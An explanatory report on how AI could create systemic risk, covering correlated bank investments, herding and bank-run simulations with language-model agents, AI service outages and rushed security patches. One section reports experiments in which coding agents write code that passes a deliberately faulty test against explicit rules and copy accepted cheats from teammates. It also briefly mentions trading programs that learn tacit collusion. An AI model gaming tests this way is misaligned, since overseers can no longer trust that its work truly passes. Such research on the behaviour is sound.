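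For example, suppose three assets each have an independent 10% chance of going bad. A bank that has put all its money into one asset loses 10 if that asset goes bad, and any bank that loses more than 6 fails. If three banks each specialise in a different asset, each fails 10% of the time, but all three fail together only 0.1% of the time.

Now suppose each bank spreads its money equally over all three assets. One bad asset costs a bank 3.3, which it can survive, but two cost it 6.7. The probability that at least two assets go bad is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%, so each bank is much less likely to fail than before. But all three banks hold identical investments, so they fail together 2.8% of the time, 28 times as often as the specialised banks.

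The regulator's dilemma is whether to prefer individually safer banks or a lower risk of losing all of them at once. Spreading the money cuts the average number of failures from 0.3 to 0.084, so spreading is the better choice if three failures are only three times as bad as one. But if costs rise as in the hospital example, where one failure costs 1, two cost 4 and three cost 100, spreading raises the expected cost from about 0.45 to 2.8.

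In this example, there is a way out. A bank that puts half its money into each of two assets fails only if both go bad, which happens 1% of the time. The effect on the system depends on which pairs the banks choose:

| Investments | Each bank fails | All three fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Each bank holds one asset, all different | 10% | 0.1% |
| Each bank holds all three equally | 2.8% | 2.8% |
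| Each bank holds the same two | 1% | 1% |
| Each bank holds a different pair | 1% | 0.1% |

The last arrangement is at least as good as the others on both measures. Beale and colleagues similarly suggest that regulators could reward banks for diversifying in different ways. But an inspector who looks at one bank at a time can't tell the last two arrangements apart, because every bank in both has the same 1% chance of failure.

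Larger reserves are another remedy. If each bank could survive a loss of up to 7, equal spreading would no longer create a dilemma, since the banks would fail only when all three assets went bad. But reserves cost money, so banks have a reason to hold as little as the rules allow.

AI could lead banks into the same investments without any of them noticing. Even banks that use different language models to assess a risk may get similar mistakes, because the models' errors are correlated. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) considers AI agents that act on their own. It argues that financial stability depends on most problems staying within one institution, so that others can absorb the losses. If many institutions rely on the same agents, a single fault reaches all of them, and there may be no institution left to absorb the loss.

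### What authorities have observed and what they expect

The Bank of England expressed several such worries in *Financial Stability in Focus: Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System* (2025). Firms that rely on a few similar trading models could take similar positions and sell at the same time. A weakness in a widely used lending model could lead many banks to underestimate the same risk and lend too cheaply. The Bank also considered the possibility of a trading model learning that market turmoil is profitable and acting in ways that cause it.

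The European Systemic Risk Board watches for threats to the EU's financial system as a whole. In *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2025), its scientific advisers include uniform models, speed and excessive trust in AI among the features that could make a crisis worse. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2026) note that herding was among the most cited risks in a 2024 International Monetary Fund (IMF) report on AI in capital markets.

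These are mostly projections, though the IMF's report did contain some observations. Exchange-traded funds run with AI replaced their holdings about once a month, far more often than other actively managed funds, and they also traded more during the market turmoil of March 2020. This is evidence of fast trading, but it doesn't establish that the funds copied one another or made prices fall further. In their June 2026 slides, Hansen and Lee describe AI adoption as at an early stage, with its effects on whole markets still to come.

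Regulators also lack the data to settle the question. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together regulators and central banks from the main economies, proposed ways to measure AI use and dependence on a few suppliers. *AI's growth leaves financial regulators struggling to catch up* (The Star, 2025) reports that the FSB considered this monitoring at an "early stage", with significant gaps.

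Official warnings grew more urgent in 2026, but they concerned more than one danger. In August, FSB chair Andrew Bailey warned that markets were vulnerable to a disorderly fall and that the most advanced AI models posed risks. *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets* (Randall, 2026) describes this and similar warnings from US and Canadian regulators. The officials cited high share prices, borrowing by small investors and weaknesses in cybersecurity. Investors who have overpaid for shares in AI companies could lose a great deal even if no AI system ever made a trade.

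In October 2026 the Financial Stability Board (FSB) completed a list of 12 practices for financial institutions that adopt AI. The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026) reports that the FSB recommends firms set clear triggers for when an AI agent must ask a person for approval. The law firm Orrick (2026) explains that the June draft of these practices was not an international standard and that the FSB did not design it for the risks of the most advanced models.

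Human approval would slow an agent down and might catch a foolish order. But it could help less in a crisis, when staff at every bank would see the same falling prices and might all approve the same sale. *AI ethics and systemic risks in finance* criticises financial rules for assuming that regulators can trace instability to a particular firm. In the flash crash, a check on each program would have found most of them working normally.

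### Do language models follow the herd?

Traders herd when they ignore their own information and follow others, which can push prices far from what an asset is worth. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025) tests language models for herding by repeating an experiment that Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino ran with 32 finance professionals in London.

In the experiment, an asset is worth either 0 or 100. Each trader gets a private clue about its value, which is right 70% of the time, and can see the price and earlier trades. The trader decides whether to buy, sell or do nothing. The price rises after a purchase and falls after a sale. In one version the price adjusts fully to each trade, so traders should always follow their own clue. In the other it adjusts slowly, and following the crowd can be profitable.

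Hansen and Lee replaced the professionals with four language models from Anthropic, Meta and Amazon. The models fully followed their own clue in 61% of decisions in the first version and 97% in the second, compared with 46% and 51% for the professionals. They traded in the same direction regardless of their clue in 9% and 0% of decisions, compared with 19% and 12% for the professionals. Even in that 9%, they traded against the crowd.

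The reason for the difference is less encouraging. Most of the models gave little weight to what other traders did. In one case, the price was 62 after four purchases and one sale. The model reasoned that the asset was worth 70 if its clue was good and 30 if it was bad, so it would buy on a good clue and sell on a bad one. It should have treated the earlier purchases as evidence too. Hansen and Lee calculated that the asset was worth 96 with a good clue and 83 with a bad one, so buying was the better choice either way.

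A bank would probably try to correct this mistake. When Hansen and Lee told the models whenever it was profitable to follow the crowd, the models followed it in 47% of decisions in the second version. Their average expected payoff rose from 3.8 to 15 in the experiment's currency. Commercial trading systems may therefore follow the crowd more often than the models in the main experiment did, because doing so can be profitable.

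The models could also misread an unfamiliar signal. Their instructions normally used neutral colours for good and bad clues. When red meant good and green meant bad, the share of decisions in the second version that correctly followed the clue fell to 51%, and 25% were the opposite of what the clue indicated. Claude 3.5 made all of these reversed decisions, while the newer Claude 3.7 behaved much as before. Newer models may avoid this mistake, but if everyone in a market had used the faulty model, every trader would have bought on bad news.

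### Why other simulations find more trouble

Hansen and Lee gave every trader an independent clue, so even identical models had different reasons to buy or sell. They deliberately left out two other ways AI could make traders act alike: shared models and collusion. In a real market, thousands of systems may read the same news at the same moment. If they interpret it the same way, following their own information will make them all trade in the same direction.

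*Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026) simulates a bank run, where one agent's caution harms the others. In each of 12 rounds, 15 depositors decide whether to leave their money in a bank. The bank pays early withdrawals from cash and then by selling assets at a discount, so each withdrawal makes it weaker. The bank can survive if enough depositors stay, but a depositor who expects others to leave has good reason to leave first.

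Fu and colleagues tested seven language models, using copies of a single model for every role in each run. The bank failed in 77% of runs, and with four of the seven models it failed every time. In a second setting, where eight lenders decided whether to renew their loans to a company, 83% of runs failed. Only 23% failed in a third setting, where investors could wait before backing a new project and got their money back if it didn't go ahead. Waiting did little harm to other investors, whereas each withdrawal drained the bank.

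These figures don't show that AI agents are worse than people, because the simulation had no human players. People run on banks too, and depositors tried to withdraw more than $40 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in one day in March 2023. Fu and colleagues also chose settings in which both success and failure were possible. Agents reported a probability of withdrawing, and the simulation used it to pick their action at random. An agent that reported only a 10% chance in each of 12 rounds would have about a 72% chance of withdrawing at some point, so the design may have turned mild caution into a run.

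When the depositor agents could form a coalition and commit to staying, the failure rate fell from 77% to 26%. Offering them payment to stay was less effective against runs, and fewer of them committed early. In the successful groups, many agents had committed before withdrawals began to trigger more withdrawals.

Simulations of share trading have produced conflicting results on whether language models create bubbles. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders (2025)* found that the models usually kept prices near the asset's true value and seldom reproduced the booms and busts of human markets. *Dissecting AI Trading (2026)* found that AI traders had many human biases, which affected market stability. It also found that instructions could change these tendencies considerably, so different prompts may partly explain the conflict.

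There is more agreement that AI traders vary less than human ones. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* found that AI traders got more similar results than people did. *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans? (2025)*, which tested OpenAI's older GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, also found a narrower range of strategies. AI traders with similar strategies might keep prices sensible in ordinary conditions, but there would be fewer buyers when they all sold.

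Collusion requires different conditions. Hansen and Lee describe a study by Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) in which trading programs that learned by trial and error came to coordinate their trades and earned more than they would have in a competitive market. Such coordination costs other investors money, though it need not cause a crash.

| Study | How agents affect one another | Main result |
|---|---|---|
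| Hansen and Lee | They see earlier trades, but each has its own clue | Little herding unless told when it is profitable |
| Fu and colleagues | Each withdrawal weakens a shared bank | The bank usually fails |
| Dou, Goldstein and Ji | Programs repeatedly trade and learn from their profits | Tacit collusion |

Together, the experiments suggest that AI could reduce panics that begin when people blindly copy one another, but they give much less reason to expect fewer runs in which leaving early is sensible.

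### Cheating that spreads between AI agents

AI agents can also influence one another outside markets, for example when they share a record of their work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting an agent again in each round it worked. The agents had to solve programming problems, but one test for each problem was wrong, so correct code always failed it. An agent could submit correct code anyway, report the faulty test, or cheat by writing code that produced the wrong answer the test required. Its instructions forbade this kind of cheating.

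Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then put agents in teams where each could read its teammates' previous submissions, which an automatic system labelled as accepted if they passed the tests. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Some agents also cheated without an example to copy. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33% of agents in these teams cheated. Vaid traced this largely to a sentence telling teams that their code would be accepted if it passed the tests they could see. When Vaid removed the sentence, only 4 of 68 team agents cheated. When agents working alone received the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated.

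Agents copied cheats partly because the cheats had been accepted. Adding a note that an audit had reversed an acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. But rejecting cheats didn't stop agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34% of agents that then saw them still cheated. Agents may have treated acceptance as permission, but they could also see code in the record that passed a test no honest solution could pass.

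Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and no submission was labelled as accepted. On the first problem, the share of cheating agents rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when honest agents said nothing. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On a second problem, however, all 3,055 agents followed the rules.

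Warnings worked well if they came early. In a team with one cheater and no labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated when there was no warning, 12 did after one warning and 2 did after two. But once the system had accepted the cheat, 82% still cheated after an honest agent warned them. Commitments in the simulated bank runs also worked best before the harmful pattern was established.

The results depend heavily on the model. Most experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments and used only programming problems with a faulty test, so the figures don't show how often cheating would start or spread in ordinary work.

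The cheating agents broke an explicit rule, so their behaviour wasn't sensible in the way a cautious depositor's was. But the automatic check did what its designers had built it to do, and most agents followed the rule when they worked alone. A company that tested one agent at a time could therefore approve an agent that might cheat once it joined a team. In both the flash crash and these experiments, systems relied on a signal that other systems could distort. The selling program relied on trading volume, and the agents on a label that a cheat could earn.

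### What circuit breakers can and cannot stop

A circuit breaker automatically pauses trading when prices move too far or too fast. The five-second pause in 2010 worked because the E-Mini contracts were still worth roughly what they had been that morning. The pause gave buyers the moment they needed to recognise this, and it interrupted the loop in which each sale triggered another.

US exchanges now halt all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7% in a day, and again at 13%. If it falls by 20%, they close until the next day. Individual shares have separate limits. Exchanges used the market-wide halts four times in March 2020, as the coronavirus spread, but prices continued to fall for days after the last one. The halts gave investors more time to think but didn't remove their real reasons to expect lower profits.

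Hansen and Lee make a similar distinction. Circuit breakers can help when traders follow the crowd against their own interests. They help less when following the crowd is the right decision for each trader, for example because a bank does not have enough money to cover its losses, and the underlying weakness needs attention.

A badly designed circuit breaker can make a panic worse. In January 2016 China introduced a system that halted trading across the stock market when it fell 5% and closed it for the day when it fell 7%. Investors who feared being unable to sell had a reason to sell sooner as prices approached the limit. Trading ended early on two of the first four days, and regulators then suspended the system.

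Trading pauses also need coordination. In the flash crash, the exchange's pause gave buyers time to return to the E-Mini market. But individual firms paused separately to protect themselves, which left fewer buyers in the market for shares.

Slow or hidden failures may never trigger a pause. If banks use similar models and all become too willing to lend, no sudden fall in price sets off an alarm. The losses may appear years later, after the loans have gone bad. A pause also wouldn't remove a bad example from the memory of an AI agent that had already seen it. In Vaid's experiments, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the figure was 39%, close to the 32% among agents that had never seen a cheat. Vaid recommends checking work against hidden tests before labelling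 it as accepted, so that other agents don't learn from a cheat.

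## What stops working when an AI service, or something it depends on, fails?

When an AI service goes down, its customers have to wait for a repair, switch to a fallback or stop work, whereas an exchange can pause a market and reopen it minutes later. How much of a society an outage stops depends on how many organisations use the same provider and on what the provider itself needs in order to run.

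### Who supplies AI to businesses

Three companies supply most of the language models that businesses pay for. The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic received 40% of business spending on these models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Measured by the sum of squared market shares, a common method in economics, the market is as concentrated as one split equally among about 3.5 companies. These figures are only a rough guide to the present market, because they are a year old and come from a survey of roughly 500 American decision-makers by Menlo, which is an investor in Anthropic.

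The model companies depend on a similarly small group of suppliers. Synergy Research Group, which tracks the cloud industry, found that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had a little over 60% of the world market for cloud infrastructure in late 2025. Nvidia, AMD and Google design AI chips, but the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones. A fault at a cloud company can take a chatbot down within minutes. If TSMC stopped production, chatbots would keep running on the chips already in data centres, but providers would struggle to replace those chips or add more.

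AI companies also rent computers from their rivals. SpaceX, which develops the chatbot Grok, now makes more than half its money by renting computers to two of Grok's competitors, according to *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026). Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for one data centre, Colossus 1 in Memphis, according to *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). ITPro reports that Anthropic also uses infrastructure from Amazon, Google, Broadcom and Microsoft. Having several suppliers protects Anthropic against the loss of one site only if the others have enough spare capacity to take over.

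### How often AI services fail

Ookla runs Downdetector, a website where people report that a service isn't working. The company analysed 3.72 million American reports from January 2025 to mid-April 2026 and counted a disruption day whenever a service received more than ten times its median number of daily reports. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot together had six disruption days in the first quarter of 2025, 16 in the last quarter of that year and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, according to Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026).

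The rise is less dramatic than it looks, because Claude accounted for 39 of the 51 disruption days in early 2026. Ookla compared each day with the median for the whole period, and for the first half of 2025 Claude had almost no reports. Once Claude became popular, even a moderately bad day could exceed ten times that median. The other three services had 12 disruption days between them, up from at most six a year earlier. ChatGPT had two of the 12, and its median number of daily reports was lower in April 2026 than in April 2025, although many more people were using OpenAI's coding tool, Codex.

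Some of the largest disruptions began with a cloud company. IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla*, a summary of the same analysis, reports more than 315,000 complaints about a failure at Amazon's cloud business on 20 October 2025 and nearly 96,000 about one at Microsoft's nine days later. ChatGPT's worst day, 2 December, produced about 68,000. Complaint counts depend on how many users a service has and how patient those users are.

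Providers' own figures suggest an improvement during 2026. Uptime Institute (2026), which studies the reliability of data centres, found that Anthropic's service for software developers was available 99.05% of the time over the 90 days to late April. The institute considers this level, equivalent to about 20 hours of disruption, substandard for business use. By early September the figure was 99.5%, or about 11 hours of disruption, according to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime*. The figure for OpenAI's equivalent service was 99.94%, or a little over an hour.

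### The day three chatbots failed

On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages within a few hours of each other. *Widespread AI outage underway* (Walker, 2026) describes this as unusual, since each often fails alone. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) lists the companies' explanations, and Notebookcheck gives the times of the main Claude incident and the longer ChatGPT one.

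| Service | Time of trouble (UTC) | Cause given by the company |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 13:26 to 16:16 | An unspecified infrastructure issue |
| Grok | 13:30 to about 17:00 | An outage at the Memphis computing centre |
| ChatGPT | 14:43 to 16:55, with varying severity | A routing error until 15:17, no cause given for later errors |

Nobody has confirmed a common cause. For Claude and Grok, the best candidate is a problem in Memphis, because their troubles began within minutes of each other and SpaceX's AI division, SpaceXAI, apologised to its "compute partners". But the company didn't name those partners, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026). Some reports blamed a Microsoft data centre region in the eastern United States, though Notebookcheck found no such failure in Microsoft's public record.

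ChatGPT's outage may have been a coincidence, but ITPro mentions speculation that people who had lost access to Claude and Grok moved to ChatGPT and overloaded it. This would have been a cascade, with the failure of some services causing another to fail. OpenAI's explanation, a routing error, is evidence against overload in the first half-hour, but a surge of new users could still have contributed to the later errors.

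The main ChatGPT and Claude incidents on 3 September overlapped for 78 minutes, much longer than a rough calculation would predict if the services failed independently. Notebookcheck gives an availability over 90 days of 99.64% for ChatGPT and 99.4% for the Claude website. At those rates, independent failures would be expected to overlap for 0.0036 × 0.006 of the time, or less than three minutes in 90 days. The long overlap doesn't prove a shared cause, because some incidents affect only a fraction of users, and engineers at both companies probably release most changes during the same American working hours, when traffic is also heaviest.

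A business that had paid for two of these chatbots, one as a backup for the other, may have lost both. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* points out that separate failures at the same time can harm customers as much as a shared one. Google reported no fault with Gemini, so customers who had chosen it as their backup probably still had a working chatbot, but they could hardly have known this in advance. Notebookcheck recommends a smaller model that runs on the customer's own computer. It would do the work less well, but it wouldn't share a data centre or an internet connection with the main service.

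### Dependence in both directions

AI services need electricity, telecommunications and water for cooling, and the companies that provide these are beginning to need AI. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, Carnegie Endowment, December 2026) argues that AI is becoming essential to managing the power grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks. It concludes that "the dependencies run both ways", so a failure in either AI or the infrastructure can spread to the other and then back.

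A simple model shows how this feedback could make a failure worse. Suppose each unit of lost power removes a units of AI service, and each unit of lost AI service removes another b units of power. An initial loss of one unit of power then grows to

1 / (1 − a × b)

The final loss is about 1.3 units if a and b are both 0.5, and about 5.3 if both are 0.9. Batteries, generators and staff who can run the grid by hand all reduce a or b, and if either is zero, the loop disappears. These values of a and b are invented, and nobody has published measurements of either for a real country.

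AI's dependence on the electricity grid is much better established than the grid's dependence on AI. A data centre can't run without power once its backup supply is exhausted. It is harder to tell how much of the grid would stop without AI, because a utility that uses AI to forecast demand can fall back on an older method, but one that lets AI operate its equipment might not be able to. Pendleton and colleagues contrast a bank, where a faulty model might send someone an unneeded fraud alert, with an electricity or water company, where a faulty control system could cut off supplies. They also expect AI to displace workers gradually, which would leave fewer people able to step in. They compare the situation to the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and acquired security problems that they still have.

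American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) also warns that interruptions at data centres could endanger vital government functions and cause failures in other critical systems. SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026) describes the same concern at Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, which emphasises that the leading AI companies and their computers are concentrated in the United States. These are forecasts by organisations that want the government to act. The four incidents below provide firmer evidence about how such failures happen, although none completed the loop.

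### Driverless cars in a power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation contributed to a power cut affecting about 130,000 customers in San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark across much of the city, and many of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the road. The company suspended its service that evening and resumed it the next day.

Waymo's cars could handle dark traffic lights. The company explained a few days later that its software treats them as four-way stops, where drivers take turns, and that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions on the day of the power cut. But a car sometimes sent a request for remote staff to confirm its interpretation of the scene. The power cut produced so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and cars waiting for a response added to the congestion.

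Waymo had introduced the checks as a precaution when it had fewer cars. The checks work well if requests arrive at random, because the staff can deal with them one after another. Suppose the staff can answer 20 requests a minute and normally receive five. If a power cut raises the number to 30, the backlog grows by ten a minute, and after an hour a new request waits half an hour. Doubling the fleet would double the requests in a power cut, so a team that coped with a small fleet could fail suddenly with a larger one.

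In this case, the human fallback was the bottleneck. The cars all depended on the same power grid and the same pool of staff, though they had no software fault in common. Waymo said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively. That should shorten the queue of requests to staff, but the cars would then make more decisions without human confirmation in the same conditions that had led Waymo to want it.

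### A file that stopped websites

Cloudflare carries and filters internet traffic for many websites. One of its products uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each visitor is to be a bot, so that customers can block unwanted bots. The model needs a file listing the traits it uses to score visitors. Because attackers change their methods quickly, Cloudflare rebuilds this file every few minutes and sends it to its entire network.

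On 18 November 2025, Cloudflare engineers changed the permissions on a database to make it more secure and reliable. The change caused a query to return duplicate entries, which enlarged a file of traits that the company's bot filter used to identify bots. The traffic software normally used about 60 traits, and it crashed when the file exceeded the limit of 200. Websites began returning errors at 11:28 UTC (Cloudflare, 2025). Vonng (2025) lists ChatGPT, Spotify and Uber among the services affected, so a fault in one company's bot filter could make another company's chatbot unreachable.

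The fault was hard to diagnose because it came and went. At first only part of the database had the new permissions, so the file the system produced every five minutes was sometimes good and sometimes bad, and the whole network recovered or failed with it. The engineers suspected an attack. By coincidence, Cloudflare's status page, which runs on other companies' equipment, also went down. The engineers replaced the file with an older copy, which restored most traffic by 14:30 and everything by 17:06.

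The older version of the software, which some customers still used, didn't crash. But its model never received a usable file, so the software gave every visitor a score of zero, which marked them all as bots. Websites that blocked bots therefore turned away real people, while websites that didn't use the scores were unaffected.

Cloudflare had good reasons to distribute the file quickly, but the speed left engineers no time to notice that it was faulty. The software had no automatic fallback to the last good copy. Customers also had trouble using their own fallbacks. The login page for Cloudflare's control panel relied on another Cloudflare product that had failed, so most people who weren't already logged in couldn't change their settings. Krebs on Security (2025) suggests that companies check afterwards whether staff moved work to personal devices or set up unapproved services during the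 outage, and plan a fallback for next time.

### Data centres that left the grid together

Northern Virginia has the world's largest cluster of data centres. On the evening of 10 July 2024, a piece of equipment failed on a high-voltage line there. NERC, which is responsible for the reliability of the North American grid, described what followed in a January 2025 incident review.

Many faults on power lines are brief, such as those caused by lightning, so automatic equipment switches the line off and then tries to reconnect it. This fault was permanent and recurred with each attempt, so the voltage dipped briefly six times within 82 seconds. Data centres have protective systems that move their computers to batteries and generators when the supply becomes unreliable. Some of these systems count the dips, and after three within a minute they disconnect the data centre from the grid until a person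 reconnects it.

About 1,500 megawatts of demand disappeared almost at once, more than the output of a typical large nuclear reactor. Power stations were now producing more electricity than people were using, so the grid's frequency rose slightly, from 60 to 60.047 hertz. Voltage in the area rose to as much as 7% above normal, and operators lowered it by switching off equipment that normally supports it. Other customers kept their power, but reconnecting the data centres by hand took hours.

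Each data centre's fallback worked, but so many data centres switched to their fallbacks at once that they caused a problem for the grid. They did so because they had similar settings, which responded to the same dips. Owners want to protect their expensive computers and have no reason to ask what settings their neighbours use. Grid operators had long planned for suddenly losing a large power station, but not for suddenly losing so much demand.

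The event involved data centres of all kinds, and NERC did not attribute it to AI. But AI is the main reason such clusters are growing. In *Securing the Race for AI, Powering the Race for the Future*, Krejsa calls the resulting demand for electricity unprecedented, and adds that it is also funding a modernisation of the grid unmatched in any other critical sector. If a larger cluster with the same settings disconnected, the voltage could rise far enough to make power stations disconnect too, and homes and hospitals could then lose power. Different settings at different sites, or equipment that tolerates more dips, would make this less likely without taking away any site's backup supply.

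### Amazon's storefront

Amazon's shopping website had several serious failures in early March 2026. The worst, on 5 March, lasted about six hours and left many customers unable to see prices or complete a purchase. Amazon attributed it to a faulty software deployment. Business Insider, citing internal documents, reported that the company lost about 6.3 million orders that day and nearly 120,000 in a failure three days earlier, when the site showed wrong delivery times.

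Amazon disputes how much AI contributed to a series of outages at the company. The Financial Times reported on 10 March that Amazon had called engineers to a meeting about the outages, and that the briefing note listed changes made with the help of generative AI among the contributing factors. Amazon replied that none of the incidents had involved code written by AI, and that only one had involved AI tools. In that one, an engineer had followed wrong advice that an AI tool had drawn from an out-of-date internal page.

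Both accounts could be largely accurate, because "AI-assisted" can mean anything from writing a whole program to answering a question about it. Even by Amazon's account, one incident involved overreliance, because the advice was wrong and nobody caught the error. But Amazon has not published a technical account as full as Cloudflare's, so outsiders can't tell whether the same changes would have gone wrong if people had made them without AI. The March failures are therefore weak evidence that AI-assisted programming makes outages more common.

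They are better evidence of tight coupling, because a single change could disrupt shopping across a continent. Amazon reasonably wanted its engineers to work faster, but Business Insider reported that the change on 5 March had bypassed the company's usual approval process. Engineers could fall back on reversing a bad change, but they took hours to restore the service. If AI lets a company make twice as many changes and the share of harmful ones stays the same, the company will have twice as many failures unless it also limits how far each change can spread.

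### Fewer outages, but wider ones

Large providers can be safer than the systems they replace. They have specialists on duty around the clock, keep spare equipment and can repair a fault once for all their customers. Cloudflare called the November failure its worst since 2019. No other outage in those six years had stopped most of its core traffic, a record few companies running their own servers could match. But on 5 December, another faulty change affected more than a quarter of Cloudflare's traffic for about 25 minutes.

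Most businesses are better off with fewer outages, even if each one affects more businesses at once. A design studio, for example, has little reason to care whether other studios are idle at the same time. This argument is weakest for services that normally back one another up, such as ambulance services or the three hospitals that share a triage tool.

AI companies also have less basis than cloud companies for claiming that their services are reliable. An availability of 99.05% would be poor for an ordinary business system, and although the figures have improved, they still vary widely between providers. AI services also often replace the work of staff rather than another computer system. Staff make mistakes and fall ill, but seldom all at the same time. A company that keeps enough of those staff can continue working through an outage, though more slowly.

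The available statistics can't show whether outages do more or less harm after organisations move to a large provider. Downdetector counts complaints, and status pages list only what providers choose to disclose. Neither covers the small in-house systems that organisations gave up, whose failures rarely made the news. A fair test would follow similar organisations before and after the move, counting hours lost to outages in the same way. It would also record how many organisations were down at once, which essential services stopped and whether any fallbacks worked.

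Researchers could then compare the harm from many small failures with that from a few wide ones. Because wide failures are rare, researchers would need many years of data, or records from several countries, to calculate a meaningful average. They would also need providers to disclose, at least in confidence, which data centres and suppliers they share. Without that information, nobody outside the companies can tell whether an event like that of 3 September was a common-cause failure, a cascade or bad luck.

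## Did fixes for AI-found software flaws cause the outages of November 2026?

Between 12 and 17 November 2026, a series of computer failures cut off email, grounded flights across the United States, delayed bank payments and slowed a classified intelligence network. Rushed fixes for security flaws that AI had found appear to have caused the failure at the National Security Agency (NSA), and may have caused those at the banks. Many people suspected that such fixes were behind the outages generally, but the two largest failures, at Microsoft and in US air traffic control, had other causes.

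### How a repair could cause an outage

Developers usually fix a security flaw with a patch, which is a change to the software. But a patch can break something that relied on the old version, so careful organisations test each patch before installing it on systems that people are using.

AI has made software flaws much quicker to find, and attackers can use it too. In BNN Bloomberg's *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026), Yuval Itzchakov of the security company A Security says that organisations therefore install emergency patches in core systems within hours, often without full testing, and that these patches change components everything else depends on.

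The number of fixes has grown sharply. In July 2026 Microsoft fixed at least 570 flaws, almost three times as many as in June, itself a record month. The company attributed the growth to discoveries made with the help of AI, according to Krebs (2026) in *Microsoft Patches a Record 570 Security Flaws*. In October it fixed about 1,400, compared with about 170 a year earlier, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*. In November it fixed more than 1,200, nearly 20 times as many as in November 2025. Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to help 3,000 of its own staff patch flaws exposed by Anthropic's Mythos model, as Forlini (2026) reports in *'A failure of implementation'*.

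Microsoft bundles many fixes into one update, so customers don't install 1,200 separate patches. But a bigger bundle is more likely to cause a problem. If each fix had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking something, a bundle of 60 would have a 0.6% chance of causing a problem, and a bundle of 1,200 would have an 11.3% chance.

### The PHP flaws of October

An estimated 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. On 21 October 2026, PHP's developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, which security researchers had found in audits using OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (2026).

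US agencies told organisations to update PHP immediately or take their systems offline, as DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Critical flaws in ubiquitous website software draw urgent warning from NSA, FBI*. Cerrudo (2026) reports in *PHP Vulnerability Fallout After European Government Websites Go Offline* that some European government websites did go offline. Their users lost access as they would in an outage, although the shutdowns were deliberate.

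Attackers quickly tried to exploit the flaws. Cloudflare had seen millions of attempts by 22 October, according to *PHP flaws draw millions of hacking attempts amid global push for fixes* (DiMolfetta, 2026). An attempt is much less serious than a break-in, and one automated program can try the same trick on thousands of websites. *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (SC Media UK, 2026) reports that by 26 October attacks had succeeded against a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass exploitation. Fast patching may have prevented it, or the danger may have been smaller than it seemed.

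### Microsoft's outage

Microsoft 365, which includes Outlook email and Teams, began to fail at 16:20 UTC on 12 November and remained impaired for almost 24 hours, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*. The outage affected businesses, hospitals, police departments and schools. Some doctors couldn't send patients important updates about medication, according to press reports collected in *Microsoft Outage* (Tsai, 2026).

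The fault was in an update that Microsoft had installed in July on its gateway servers, which connect users to email and other services. Under heavy load, the update could make a server seize up, especially a newer one with many processor cores. Microsoft's load tests missed the problem because they had focused on weaker machines with fewer cores (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*). The update then ran worldwide without trouble for more than three months.

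In its final report, published on 20 November, Microsoft (2026) says three conditions exposed the defect. Maintenance had reduced the number of available servers, Teams traffic had moved to the gateways used for email, and North American traffic was at its peak. The gateways could normally have handled all three at once. But when some servers froze, the system sent their traffic to healthy servers, which then froze too.

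Within two hours, more than 80% of the servers had stopped responding. If traffic had stayed constant and spread evenly, the remaining servers would have faced about five times their normal load. Recovery was slow because the waiting traffic overwhelmed servers as soon as they restarted. Microsoft's usual tools for reversing a bad change were also slow to help because the change was months old.

The outage was a cascade, but there is little reason to blame a rushed security patch. The July update had passed load testing, and Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) describes it as a Windows fix made only for the gateway servers, without calling it a security fix. Microsoft released a record number of security fixes in the same month, but nobody has produced evidence that the two were connected. The company said the outage was "not related to cyber or AI / agents", though it had an obvious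 interest in saying so.

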